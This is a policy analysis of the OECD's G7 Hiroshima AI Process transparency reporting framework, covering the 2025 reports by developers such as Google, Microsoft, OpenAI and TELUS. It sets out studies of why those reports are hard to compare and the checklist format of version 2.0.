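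The OECD kept accepting reports, so published totals for the first round range from 19 to 25. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's September 2025 analysis, covers 20 reports. Bogen and colleagues studied 24 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit.

| Total | Date of the latest report | New since the previous total | Where the figure appears |
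|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | – | First publication |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital | OECD analysis, September 2025 |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues, January 2026 |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys | Later OECD count |

On its page about version 2.0, the OECD mixes up two of these totals. It says that the first round produced 25 reports and that its 2025 paper analysed them, but five of the 25 did not exist when the paper came out. The paper's findings therefore do not cover Amazon's practices, for example.

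Nine of the 24 organisations in Bogen and colleagues' study were Japanese and seven were American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. The Indian company Infosys reported later. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported in 2025, although all three countries belong to the G7. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. South Korea's only report came from Fayston Preparatory School. Naver and Samsung Electronics had both signed the Seoul commitments but did not submit reports.

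Only some frontier AI developers took part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* listed eight examples of such developers as of March 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported, Meta and xAI were eligible but did not, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent were not eligible. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, took part, but Mistral AI did not. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI were still missing from the OECD's list in November 2026.

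The eligibility rule also excluded organisations from some countries that support the Hiroshima process's principles. Bogen and colleagues count 13 such countries in the process's Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates, the home of G42, another Seoul signatory.

Seven of the 17 task force members reported, or eight if Google's report also counts for Google DeepMind. Three of the other nine, DFKI, LNE and SaferAI, are not companies and may have had little to report. The remaining six are companies that helped to shape the questionnaire but did not answer it in 2025: Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenText. Although Bogen and colleagues sought out organisations that knew the framework but had not reported, they do not explain why any particular developer did not report.

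### What the OECD found in 20 reports

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the September analysis, gives almost no counts for its ten main findings. It describes practices as common among "many" or "most" organisations, or as limited to a small number.

The OECD found that organisations assess risk by combining measurements with expert judgement. Developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. In its earlier review of the first 19 reports, the OECD noted that larger companies often focus on risks to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones often focus on risks in their own sector. Many organisations also used existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, to classify risks. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, highlighted this influence of European law on companies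 based elsewhere.

Many organisations reported red-teaming, and a growing number used AI tools to test other AI systems. Some also reported purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together to improve a system's security. All of the first 19 organisations reported several layers of protection, such as fine-tuning a model, testing it in a secure environment and monitoring it in use. But those 19 include a school and a consultancy with fewer than ten employees, so "several layers" must be a very broad category, and readers cannot use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

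Most organisations had either added AI to their existing risk management or set up separate structures for it, sometimes with board oversight. Some relied on outside audits or expert panels. Organisations had incident response plans, and several published updates or exchanged threat information with other companies.

The finding on labelling is more informative because it separates a common practice from a rare one. Most organisations tell users they are dealing with AI, through disclaimers or product design. Few have technical tools for marking AI-made content, such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures, and most that do are large companies running pilots. This low adoption is probably real, since organisations had no obvious reason to understate their progress.

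Other findings are stronger than the evidence supports. The OECD writes that investment in AI safety is "growing" and that governance efforts are "expanding", but one round of reports cannot show a trend, except through companies' accounts of their own past. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports show that developers say they are taking such steps, and the OECD had not checked what they said.

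### Four developers answer the same question

The four large developers that met or nearly met the April deadline (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) all answered "yes" to question 1d, on the use of incident reports, so the form's only yes-or-no question does not distinguish them. They can say more in answer to question 1c, which covers how an organisation tests whether a model or system is fit to move beyond the development stage.

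Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a one-sentence answer that directs readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Of the report's 39 answers, 33 do little more than refer readers to other Anthropic pages, and much of the ten-page document consists of the OECD's own questions. Anthropic also states that it updates the hub with every model release, so readers cannot use the report as a record of how the company tested its models in April 2025.

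Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) devotes several paragraphs to testing. Google distinguishes evaluations, which mostly measure known risks, from red-teaming, which can also find unknown ones. It lists four risks it evaluates in its most advanced models: self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive hacking, harm to children, and persuasion. It names two internal red teams, one for security and one for harmful content, and mentions public hacking events and AI agents that look for weaknesses in other AI systems. The report explains well how Google organises its testing but does not say how any model performed.

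In its free-text answer to question 1f, on outside expertise, Google says that some outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 full-time and others for one or two days a week. This is almost detailed enough to be useful for comparison, but Google does not name the groups or say how many weeks they tested, so readers cannot work out how much testing took place.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the most concrete answer to 1c. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names organisations that have tested its models, including the American and British AI Safety Institutes, METR and Apollo, and points to the report on its o1 model for some of their findings. The names let an outsider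 ask METR or Apollo about the work. But the red-teaming figures measure only effort, and they don't show how much time each person spent on the model. GPT-4o was also almost a year old when the report was published, and OpenAI does not say whether it tested later models as widely.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is strongest in describing how the company tests its systems. Experts first attack a system by hand, then software generates many variations of their attacks, and finally AI tools simulate conversations and grade the harm in the system's replies. Product teams do the manual testing of their own lower-risk systems, and a central AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, does it for those that Microsoft classes as high-risk. A company setting up its own testing could copy this division of labour. The figures in Microsoft's answer measure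 the popularity of its free red-teaming software, not the safety of any model.

None of the four states in this answer which test result would stop a release, although a test of fitness needs such a standard. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come closer in question 1a, where they describe the thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before it deploys a model with a "High" capability score.

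Question 1e, which begins with the measures a company uses to evaluate risk and their caveats, shows a different pattern.

| Company | Measures it describes | Caveats it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refers to its Transparency Hub | Refers to its Transparency Hub |
| Google | Benchmarks for safety, privacy and security, and one for factual accuracy | None |
| Microsoft | No specific measure | Evaluation science is immature; benchmarks lose validity over time, carry over poorly to real use and cover too few languages |
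| OpenAI | How often outputs are flagged, quality scores, differences between demographic groups, expert judgement | Some harms are hard to quantify, models change, and acceptable risk depends on the product |

Google and Microsoft each answered only half of this part of the question. OpenAI covered both halves but gave no scores. Microsoft's caveats are the most useful to another developer because they explain why a good benchmark result may not mean a product is safe.

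Omissions in these reports can also mislead. OpenAI and Microsoft both mention biological weapons in their answers to question 1a, but Google does not mention them anywhere in the section on identifying and evaluating risk. Google DeepMind was one of the three developers whose own tests led them to strengthen safeguards against this danger in 2025, yet a reader comparing the three reports could conclude that Google does not test for it. An omission may mean only that the person who filled in the form chose other examples.

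A report's length is also a poor guide to its content. According to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, the 24 reports total 500 pages, with a median of about 18. The nine Japanese reports are each 10 to 18 pages long. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Microsoft's, the longest at 60 pages, repeats its introductory paragraph twice in a row and refers to a "Section 5D" that the questionnaire does not have.

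Bogen and colleagues suggest that the developers of the largest models may give less detail in the form than others do, because they refer readers to documents they have already published. They see this as a paradox, since these companies face the closest public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail. Smaller organisations with fewer such documents more often answered directly. Anthropic's report fits their account of the large developers well, but OpenAI's fits it only in part.

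### What the companies hoped to gain

Ema and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and two other Japanese universities interviewed people from 11 companies in April and May 2025 to find out why the companies report at all. Seven of the companies were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes on each company and usually spoke to the people who had drafted its answers, though in a few cases they spoke only to someone at its Japanese branch.

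The interviewees took part as individuals and the researchers promised them anonymity, which should have encouraged frankness. But some sessions brought several companies together, and people may be less frank in front of a competitor. The researchers also report what "some" or "many" interviewees said, without giving numbers.

By July the interviews had covered one more company, Anthropic. The slide deck *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema Lab, The University of Tokyo, 2025) thanks 12 organisations, the same 12 companies that had pledged a report before the launch and delivered it in April. The other seven early respondents, including all three of the smallest organisations, had not taken part. The interviews are therefore a good source on large companies that had committed in advance, but not on why a firm with fewer than ten employees would spend time on the form.

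Ema and colleagues identified five audiences that companies had in mind:

- *International bodies*, such as the OECD and the G7. Companies wanted to be visible and to show that they follow emerging norms.
- *National policymakers and regulators*, whose trust companies wanted and whose future rules they hoped to influence.
- *Business clients and technical partners*, who need details for supplier checks and contracts.
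- *The general public*, in which the researchers include shareholders and students looking for jobs. Here companies hoped for trust and a better reputation.
- *Their own employees*, who would gain a shared understanding of how the company governs AI.

Different audiences need different answers. An engineer at a client company may want the details of a testing method, while a student considering where to work needs it explained in plain language. Ema and colleagues advise each company to state its main audience at the start of its report. They oppose separate questionnaires for different audiences because they think these would make the framework less coherent. Bogen and colleagues suggest that one report could serve several audiences if it had a simple summary and a technical annex.

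Many interviewees said that reporting had helped their own company, even when they had written the report for outsiders. To answer the questions, they had to bring several departments together, which helped staff agree on who was responsible for what. Several participants likewise told the OECD that reporting improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Reporting also took effort, though some companies mostly rearranged material they had already published. Others had to collect new information, and several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments concerned.

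This evidence comes from people who had just done the work and may have wanted to see it as worthwhile. Still, the benefit is plausible, and a company could in principle get it by filling in the questionnaire without publishing the answers. Publication matters mainly because it gives staff a deadline and managers a reason to take part.

### What the Brookings survey adds

The OECD and the Tokyo researchers had relied on organisations that completed the form. Bogen and colleagues also wanted to hear from people who had not completed it, and from potential readers. They received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups, developers and deployers. Among survey respondents who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group.

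About half of the respondents were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited this convenience sample through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so it does not represent any wider population. People who follow AI policy online are more likely than most to have heard of the framework, and awareness among businesses that buy AI is probably lower. In the published list of survey questions, the only answers on familiarity are "yes" and "no", so it is unclear how the researchers identified those who knew the framework only slightly.

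Survey respondents who had submitted a report could say whether completing it had encouraged changes to their organisation's policies. Bogen and colleagues do not publish how many said yes. They found that reporting can help a company identify gaps and clarify responsibilities, but, as with the Tokyo interviews, there is no count or named example of a policy that changed.

The study also discloses ties to companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and all three submitted reports. Co-author Joshua Meltzer contributed while at Brookings and had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Another co-author, Karen Kornbluh, is a former American ambassador to the OECD. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. The ties give little reason to doubt the study's criticism of large developers, which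 goes against the donors' interests. They give more reason for caution about its more favourable claims, such as that the framework has "significant value".

### Uses so far and uses still hoped for

By late 2026, the OECD, the Tokyo group and the Brookings group had all studied the reports, and Japan's communications ministry had used them to write a guide to joining the framework. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), published in June, collects common elements and good practices from the first reports and explains question by question what an answer might contain. This is a real use by a government, though a slightly circular one, since the guide was meant to help other organisations write more reports.

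Some of the Tokyo interviewees had also looked at other companies' reports and remarked on how much the level of detail varied. This is a first step towards the peer learning the OECD hopes for, but neither the Tokyo nor the Brookings study names a company that changed a test or a security rule because of what it had read.

Some small organisations used the form as advertising. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller developers mixed substance with promotion, or cited many standards to look more mature than their size would suggest. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, used its report to describe how it advises clients. A firm like this benefits from appearing on the same OECD page as Google and OpenAI, even if no one studies its answers.

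There is little evidence yet that the reports benefit customers. Interviewees who sell to other businesses expected their reports to help with procurement, but Bogen and colleagues give no example of a purchase or contract that a report influenced. They also found that deployers, who are among those who could gain most from the framework, remain largely unfamiliar with it.

Large buyers may not need the reports much. The OECD found that companies selling to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, so a bank with a big order can ask its supplier for documents that the supplier would not publish. A small firm has less bargaining power and would gain more from a public source. According to the Japanese guide, Canada's government recommended the Hiroshima framework during its 2025 G7 presidency, listing it as a resource in a toolkit for small and medium-sized businesses adopting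 AI. This does not show that small businesses have followed the recommendation.

Investors are another possible audience. One Tokyo interviewee thought that companies would have a strong reason to report if shareholders and institutional investors valued the framework. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言*, a policy proposal on transparency and the proper use of AI, point out that shareholder proposals on AI transparency have increased since 2023. They argue that investors need public information because companies can make other disclosures only to business customers or regulators. The increase shows that some shareholders want to know more about AI, but not that they read Hiroshima reports or would find what they want there.

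As a more direct incentive, Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or provide funding. This could attract developers that have so far seen no reason to take part. But since nobody checks what the reports say, it would also give companies more reason to make their practices sound better than they are.

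## Why answers to the same question are hard to compare

Comparing two reports rarely shows how the organisations differ, even though all 24 organisations that had reported by November 2025 answered the same 39 questions. Hersey described wide variance in the first 20 reports and attributed it partly to the unstructured form. Some of the variance reflects real differences between the organisations, and some reflects what they chose to disclose.

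### Different units and roles

An organisation can describe its testing as a whole or how it tested one product or model. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 reports covered company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models.

OpenAI's answer to question 1c, on testing before release, describes its red-teaming in general terms, then gives the example of GPT-4o without saying whether that model's testing was typical. For question 1f, on outside expertise, OpenAI only refers readers back to this answer. In its 2025 report, the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS describes only a company-wide procedure, under which an internal assessment determines how much testing each system needs. A reader comparing the two answers is therefore comparing OpenAI's testing of one model with TELUS's general procedure.

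The organisations also wrote from different positions in the industry. Bogen and colleagues counted eight that wrote mainly as developers, six that wrote mainly as deployers, and ten that combined the two or took another approach. For two of the 24 reports picked at random, there is only about a 16% chance that both organisations wrote mainly as developers or both mainly as deployers.

An organisation's role affects what it can know. Bogen and colleagues note that niche application providers and advisory firms often have little insight into the companies that supply them. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, for example, may not know what data the model was trained on. TELUS answers "yes" to question 3d, which is about the sources of training data, but then describes the guidance and frequently asked questions it gives users of its customer-support chatbot and does not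 mention any source of training data. A count of "yes" answers would group TELUS with a developer that describes its data.

The same omission can also mean different things depending on the company. Telecommunications operators and IT firms mostly described their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, and wrote little about the dangers of the most capable models. Saying little about them is unremarkable for a phone network operator but would matter for a frontier AI developer.

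### Undefined terms

Question 1f is partly about whether an organisation uses "external independent expertise" to assess risks. The questionnaire does not define the phrase. Google, Microsoft, TELUS Digital (a technology services company in the same group as TELUS) and Fayston Preparatory School all report using such expertise, but they mean quite different things by it.

| Organisation | Examples of outside expertise |
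|---|---|
| Google | Domain experts and a government body that designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5 |
| Microsoft | Specialist evaluators, experts who write test prompts, advisers on translation |
| TELUS Digital | Security auditors, outside lawyers, forensic investigators and its own internal audit department |
| Fayston Preparatory School | Specialists in accreditation and AI policy whom it consulted while writing its rules |

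An internal audit department may be independent of the teams it audits, but it is still part of the company. Outside lawyers are external but do not usually test models.

The meaning of "red-teaming" varies almost as much. Microsoft uses "adversarial testing" to mean manual red-teaming. Google's external red-teaming includes public hacking events, research grants and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. TELUS favours purple teaming, which includes both finding and fixing faults.

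Question 1c gives red-teaming as its example of testing. TELUS Digital answered it with a list of ten kinds of software test, including unit, regression and stress tests. These check whether a program works as its designers intended, and most of them apply equally to software without AI, such as a payroll program. The company also mentions simulated attacks on its defences, but not attempts to get harmful output from an AI model. Because the answer is long and orderly, a reader in a hurry could mistake it for one of the more thorough answers on AI testing.

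Ema and colleagues in Tokyo found that broader words, such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency", also often had different nuances in different organisations. The researchers recommend using existing glossaries. A glossary would help with "external", but less with "safety", because a school and a model developer worry about different harms.

### Questions that are easy to answer with yes

Bogen and colleagues blame some of the vagueness on the many yes-or-no questions, which do not require an organisation to explain what it does. Companies tended to answer questions about privacy by saying that they had policies, but few described how they obscure personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what it has learned from users' prompts. Answers about who is responsible for risks were even vaguer.

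OpenAI gives more detail than most on privacy. It filters out websites that mainly collect personal information and trains its models to refuse requests for private data. It also evaluates whether they refuse, but its answer doesn't include the results.

A "yes" is informative only if some organisations would have to answer "no". Question 4d is about whether an organisation keeps internal records of how it deals with reported incidents. Almost any company with a help desk could answer yes, and one without such records would be reluctant to admit it in public. Many questions end with "If so, how?", but respondents decide how much detail to give.

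### Plans mixed with current practice

Most organisations did not clearly distinguish what they already do from what they plan or are trying out, according to Bogen and colleagues. Fayston's report is the clearest example. The school describes a set of rules for AI in education and says openly in several sections that they are not yet in use. But it answers "yes" to question 4d because the rules require staff to log every step they take after an incident, and it does not mention there that the rules are not in force. Someone comparing organisations' answers to question 4d could easily count the school among those that already keep such records.

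Large companies also mix current work and plans, though less confusingly. In answer to question 1b, on identifying risks, Microsoft describes its current measurements at length and then introduces its plans with "Looking ahead". A careful reader can tell them apart, but a summary of Microsoft's techniques might list them together.

Answers are also hard to compare when words like "may" leave unclear what a company does. TELUS writes that it "may use" purple teaming to evaluate a system before release, which could mean that it tests nine systems in ten this way, or one in ten. TELUS Digital writes that its governance structure "may include an AI Ethics Committee or similar body", though a company should know whether it has one. Elsewhere it writes that it "appears to have" a comprehensive approach to risk, and that lessons from incidents are "likely" shared. Whoever drafted these answers seems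 to have worked from company documents without checking with the staff concerned. The tick-box attestation at the end of the form also covers such statements, which assert so little that they can hardly be false.

### Few results

Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show whether the work was effective. Bogen and colleagues say this is partly because the OECD designed the framework to document what organisations do rather than evaluate how well they do it.

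Several companies mention measurements without giving the values. TELUS uses a "query acceptance rate" and a "rejection rate" but does not give either rate or explain what counts as a rejection. Google says that some outside groups produced quantitative reports on its models but includes no figures from them. Microsoft has an AI model grade the harm in simulated conversations and checks the grades against those of human annotators, but it does not say how often the two agree. That figure would be very useful to another company considering the same method.

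TELUS Digital gives exact numbers in its answer about risk metrics. It rates a risk as low if the average score is 2.5 or less and as high if it is 3.5 or more. But these scores are for requests to change its IT systems, and the answer contains no measurement of how an AI model behaves.

### Links in place of answers

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between reports that link to additional detail, reports that link instead of answering, and reports that contain most of the information themselves. Links can lead to good information, but a reader comparing ten companies has to search ten differently structured websites.

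Some linked pages also change over time. On bias and data quality, Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub for "the latest information". On copyright, it also names the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which covers one particular model. A year later, a reader can still look up what that system card covered, but it is harder to find out what the hub contained in April 2025.

Google links to some documents that have a date or version number, often to the exact page. These include its February 2025 report on responsible AI and version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Such links are much better for comparison over time, but the same list also includes an undated help page for the Gemini app. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy text from their own publications, and briefly explain what each link contains.

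### What "not applicable" can mean

Some "not applicable" answers are reasonable. Bogen and colleagues mention software companies whose customers control the data that goes into their products. The questions on training data have little relevance to these companies.

TELUS Digital's answers are harder to interpret. Asked whether it shares information about incidents involving advanced AI systems, it says the question does not apply because it does not deploy such systems. It gives the same reason when asked about labelling AI-made content, but adds that it clearly labels its product Fuel iX as an AI system. The OECD defines "advanced AI system" so broadly that Fuel iX would probably qualify, so TELUS Digital may have understood the term more narrowly.

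"Not applicable" can therefore mean that an organisation does none of the work the question asks about, that it reads a term narrowly, or that it would prefer not to answer. Readers cannot tell which unless the organisation explains, and TELUS Digital does more than most by giving a reason.

### An invented example about adversarial testing

The following two companies and their answers are invented. Both companies answer the question "Does your organization conduct adversarial testing before releasing a model or system? If so, how?"

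Company A writes: "Yes. Internal specialists and external experts rigorously probe our models for harmful behaviour, and their findings inform our safeguards and release decisions."

Company B writes: "Yes. Our systems undergo multi-layered red-teaming, both manual and automated. We involve independent partners where appropriate and are expanding our testing of AI agents."

Readers can't tell from these answers which company does more. Company A mentions outside experts without qualification, which might count in its favour. Company B mentions automated tests, but Company A may use them too. Neither company names a system, a date or a result. Suppose instead that the form has six fixed fields, and both companies fill them in truthfully for one recent release.

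| Field | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| System | Its most capable model, in the version it released | A customer-service assistant built on another developer's model |
| Date | 2–27 March 2026; release on 14 April | 12–16 January 2026; release on 2 February |
| Tests run | 1,200 attempts by eight specialists to get help with biological weapons or hacking | 40,000 automated prompts designed to produce abuse or reveal customer data |
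| Result | 36 attempts succeeded (3%); no retest after fixes | 400 prompts succeeded (1%); 80 after fixes (0.2%) |
| Outside involvement | Two of the eight specialists, for ten working days | None |
| Current status | Complete for this model; no rule for later models | Automated tests compulsory for every release; tests of AI agents planned for late 2026 |

Company A tested a model for catastrophic misuse, while Company B tested a product for everyday faults. Company B's "where appropriate" meant that nobody from outside took part in this release, and the record for the release doesn't include the "manual" testing it mentioned. Company B also hasn't begun its work on AI agents, but it did check whether its fixes had worked, and it has a rule for future releases. Company A has done neither, which readers could not tell from its confident answer.

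Readers still cannot tell from these fields which system is safer. Company A's success rate for attacks is three times Company B's, but specialists who choose their attacks carefully may find more weaknesses per attempt than a program that sends out thousands of prompts. The companies may also have counted success differently, for example if one counted any partly useful answer and the other counted only complete instructions. A low rate can mean that a system resists attack well or that the attacks were weak. Readers would need details of the test methods to compare the figures properly.

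The table also does not show what result would have stopped either release. Each company chose which release to report, and may have chosen the one it tested most thoroughly. The organisers could limit this by requiring every company to report on its most capable model and its most widely used product. Nobody has checked the figures, and their precision does not show that they are true.

Even so, a bank looking for a customer-service assistant would learn that Company B's tests are relevant to its purchase and that it should ask about outside testing. An official concerned about biological weapons would learn that only Company A tested for them. The free-text answers would have given neither reader a reason to prefer one company or a useful question to ask the other. The questionnaire in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* (2026) only partly solves this problem.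 Organisations can tick internal and third-party red-teaming, but the item has no set fields for the system, the date or the result.

### Who gains from comparison

Whether companies would fill in such fields depends on what they stand to gain. Careful developers would benefit if readers could tell them apart from careless ones, but Bogen and colleagues note that companies with gaps in their practices may oppose changes that would expose those gaps. These companies can also leave a framework that is voluntary.

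Suppose a fully informed buyer would score four companies' practices at 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. A buyer who cannot tell their reports apart may give all four the average score of 60. Clear reports would raise the scores of the top two companies and lower those of the bottom two. The bottom two therefore have a reason to resist clearer questions or to stop reporting.

Leaving helps the two companies only if the buyer draws no conclusions from their absence. If the buyer suspects that weaker companies stay away, it will rate them both at 40, the average of 50 and 30. The company at 50 would then do better to report, which would leave only the weakest outside. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened here, the framework could demand clearer answers and lose few participants.

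It probably works poorly for the Hiroshima framework. Companies may not take part for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff or being based in a country that is not eligible. Many potential buyers also don't know the framework exists, so they cannot notice that Meta is missing.

A company with weak practices can also stay on the OECD's page and write vaguely, which is easier than leaving. Vague answers to open-ended questions don't attract attention, whereas a blank in a set field for test results would be obvious. The framework may therefore lose some participants if its questions are clearer, but some of them would have reported little that readers could use.

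The evidence on how many would leave is indirect. Participants at the Tokyo meeting objected to a sample ranking, not to clearer questions. The OECD reports that participants suggested structured answers and separate tracks for different roles, partly to improve comparability. In 2026 Microsoft argued that nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures AI risks differently, according to the trade publication IT Brief Australia. Microsoft also said it was helping to expand AILuminate, a set of shared safety benchmarks. Its support for shared measures fits the incentive argument, since a company with its own red team and extensive documentation can expect to compare well, especially on benchmarks it helps develop.

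### Why closely watched developers may write less

Incentives may also help explain why, as Bogen and colleagues noticed, the most closely watched developers give less detail than others. The researchers think competition and exposure to regulation probably influence how these companies report.

Several more specific reasons are plausible. A large developer already publishes model reports and a safety framework, and a second account in different words could contradict them. Rivals, journalists and regulators read its statements closely, so specific promises are riskier than general ones. It also gains less from taking part, because it does not need the publicity that a small consultancy gets from the OECD's page.

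However, scrutiny cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft is also under close scrutiny and wrote the longest report. Bogen and colleagues also found that large enterprise technology companies generally gave comprehensive answers. Anthropic's report may be short because the company decided to keep all its information in one place. The sample includes too few large developers to separate the effect of scrutiny from the habits of individual companies.

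### Are the reports meant for comparison at all?

Defenders of the open format reply that diversity is a strength, and that the reports exist to help organisations learn from one another, not to let outsiders rank them. Ema and colleagues argue that the reports should earn companies credit for being open, and that evaluations should consider each organisation's industry and cultural background. According to the OECD, participants also feared that a ranking would penalise honesty.

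That fear has some basis. Fayston answered "no" to question 1d, on the use of incident reports, and disclosed that its rules were not in use. A crude score would rank the school below an organisation that answered "yes" to every question without explanation. Likewise, a developer that publishes a 3% failure rate can look worse than one that publishes no rate.

Ema and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. If a ranking rewarded the number of outside testers, a company could beat OpenAI's figure of more than 100 by inviting 200 people to test for an afternoon. According to a post on the OECD's website about the Tokyo interviews, simple rankings could shift companies' attention from being transparent to signalling good performance.

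These objections apply to ranking, but readers can compare companies without ranking them. A hospital choosing between two suppliers, for example, does not need to know which of 24 organisations is best. The OECD also names the "comparability of risk mitigation measures" among the framework's expected results. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), published the day before the first deadline, repeats this aim.

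Differences between organisations justify only some of the obstacles to comparing their reports. A school and a model developer do different work, and requiring identical answers from them would hide that. Readers can instead compare organisations of the same kind, and Bogen and colleagues suggest letting them filter reports by role, size and topic. But these differences do not explain why a company leaves out the date of a test or does not say whether it has an ethics committee.

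Those omissions also make it harder to learn from the reports. A developer that wants to copy Microsoft's automated grading needs to know how often the AI's grades match human grades. One that is considering purple teaming needs to know which systems TELUS has used it on and what TELUS found. If TELUS had only planned to use the method, other companies could still borrow the idea, but they would have no evidence that it works.

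## The 2026 version and its first results

In version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework, the OECD replaced many open-ended questions with checklists of practices. It launched the new version in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. In its press release, the OECD again promised "comparable information" about AI practices. It also wanted to attract new respondents, with "a particular focus on small and medium enterprises".

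### The second pilot

Organisations from seven countries tried out the new version before its launch. According to the OECD's announcement (2026), they included model developers, application developers and deployers, and individual experts also gave their views.

Unlike the 2024 drafters, the drafters of version 2.0 could study about a year of published answers. But outsiders know even less about this pilot than about the first one. In its announcement, the OECD does not name the participants, say how many there were or describe what they found difficult. It also does not say whether anyone checked that two organisations ticking the same box meant the same thing.

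Some companies that submit reports also helped revise the form. Paula Goldman of Salesforce writes in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that her company contributed to the second version. She sees differences between countries' AI rules as a major obstacle to responsible adoption, which helps explain why a company that sells in many countries would want a common form.

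### What the new form contains

Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections of version 1.0 but has 31 numbered questions instead of 39. It also has more than 40 lettered follow-up questions, some of which apply only after a "yes". Question 2, on how an organisation finds and evaluates risks, lists 17 practices to tick, from internal red-teaming to automated monitoring. In its instructions for the pilot, the OECD estimated that version 2.0 would take three to four hours to complete, the same as its estimate for version 1.0.

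Respondents start by ticking one or more roles: model developer, application developer, deployer or other. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. Of the 31 questions, 21 carry all three symbols, so this falls short of a separate questionnaire for each role. Model developers and application developers each have 30 recommended questions, and deployers have 22. Question 18, on the sources of training data, is the only one recommended just for model developers. The symbols should make off-topic answers like TELUS's in 2025 less common.

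The question about insider threats shows how the format has changed. The left column quotes the OECD's original wording, and the right column summarises the options in the OECD's new form.

| Version 1.0, question 2g(v) | Version 2.0, question 11.D |
|---|---|
| "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" | "Insider risk protection detections", with boxes for vetting staff, monitoring for unauthorised access, training staff, having procedures for responding to insider risks, delegating the work to a provider by contract, and "other" |

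Readers can now see which measures a company claims to use. They can also distinguish a firm that relies on its cloud provider from one that doesn't mention the subject.

However, 11.D has no box for "none of these". A company that trains its staff in cybersecurity but has no way to detect a disloyal employee would have had to answer "no" to the old question, but can now tick the box for training. Respondents may also skip the boxes and describe their overall approach under "Other", so an empty box does not mean the company lacks that measure.

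Several additions fill gaps in version 1.0. Question 1 now mentions biological weapons, which the old questionnaire never did. They are listed with cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples in a single checkbox about capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, so a company with a threshold for cyberattacks alone would tick the same box as one with thresholds for all three. In question 1A, companies explain in their own words how they decide that a severe risk is "unreasonable". A footnote refers to the Seoul commitments, one of the schemes that participants in the 2024 pilot wanted the form to match.

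Question 2.A covers who decides to deploy a system, what evidence and criteria they use, and which safeguards must be in place. This could be the most useful change for readers interested in frontier AI developers, because a full answer would have to include the test result that would stop a release. The four large developers left this out of their 2025 answers on testing.

The question on systemic risk is weaker. Version 1.0 used the term without explaining it, and question 6 now refers to risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". Respondents tick which groups they work with on such risks, from regulators and academics to their own employees, and whether they do so all the time or when the need arises. They then give examples of the collaboration, but they don't have to name any cascading risk, such as thousands of businesses losing a service at once because they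 all depend on the same model.

The 2026 version focuses much more on AI agents, which use tools and act with some autonomy. In question 14, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agents. Those that do can tick four kinds of control: limits on what an agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of its actions. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which makes it easier to admit a gap and is missing from most of the form's other lists. Other parts of the form have boxes for risks from several agents interacting, for emergency controls, and for telling users when a system is acting on their behalf.

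Most questions also have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, where respondents can enter items from the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or propose new ones. If two developers name the same benchmark, readers can look up what it measures. But the field is for the benchmark's name, not the score, so two developers could give the same answer even if one's model did much worse than the other's.

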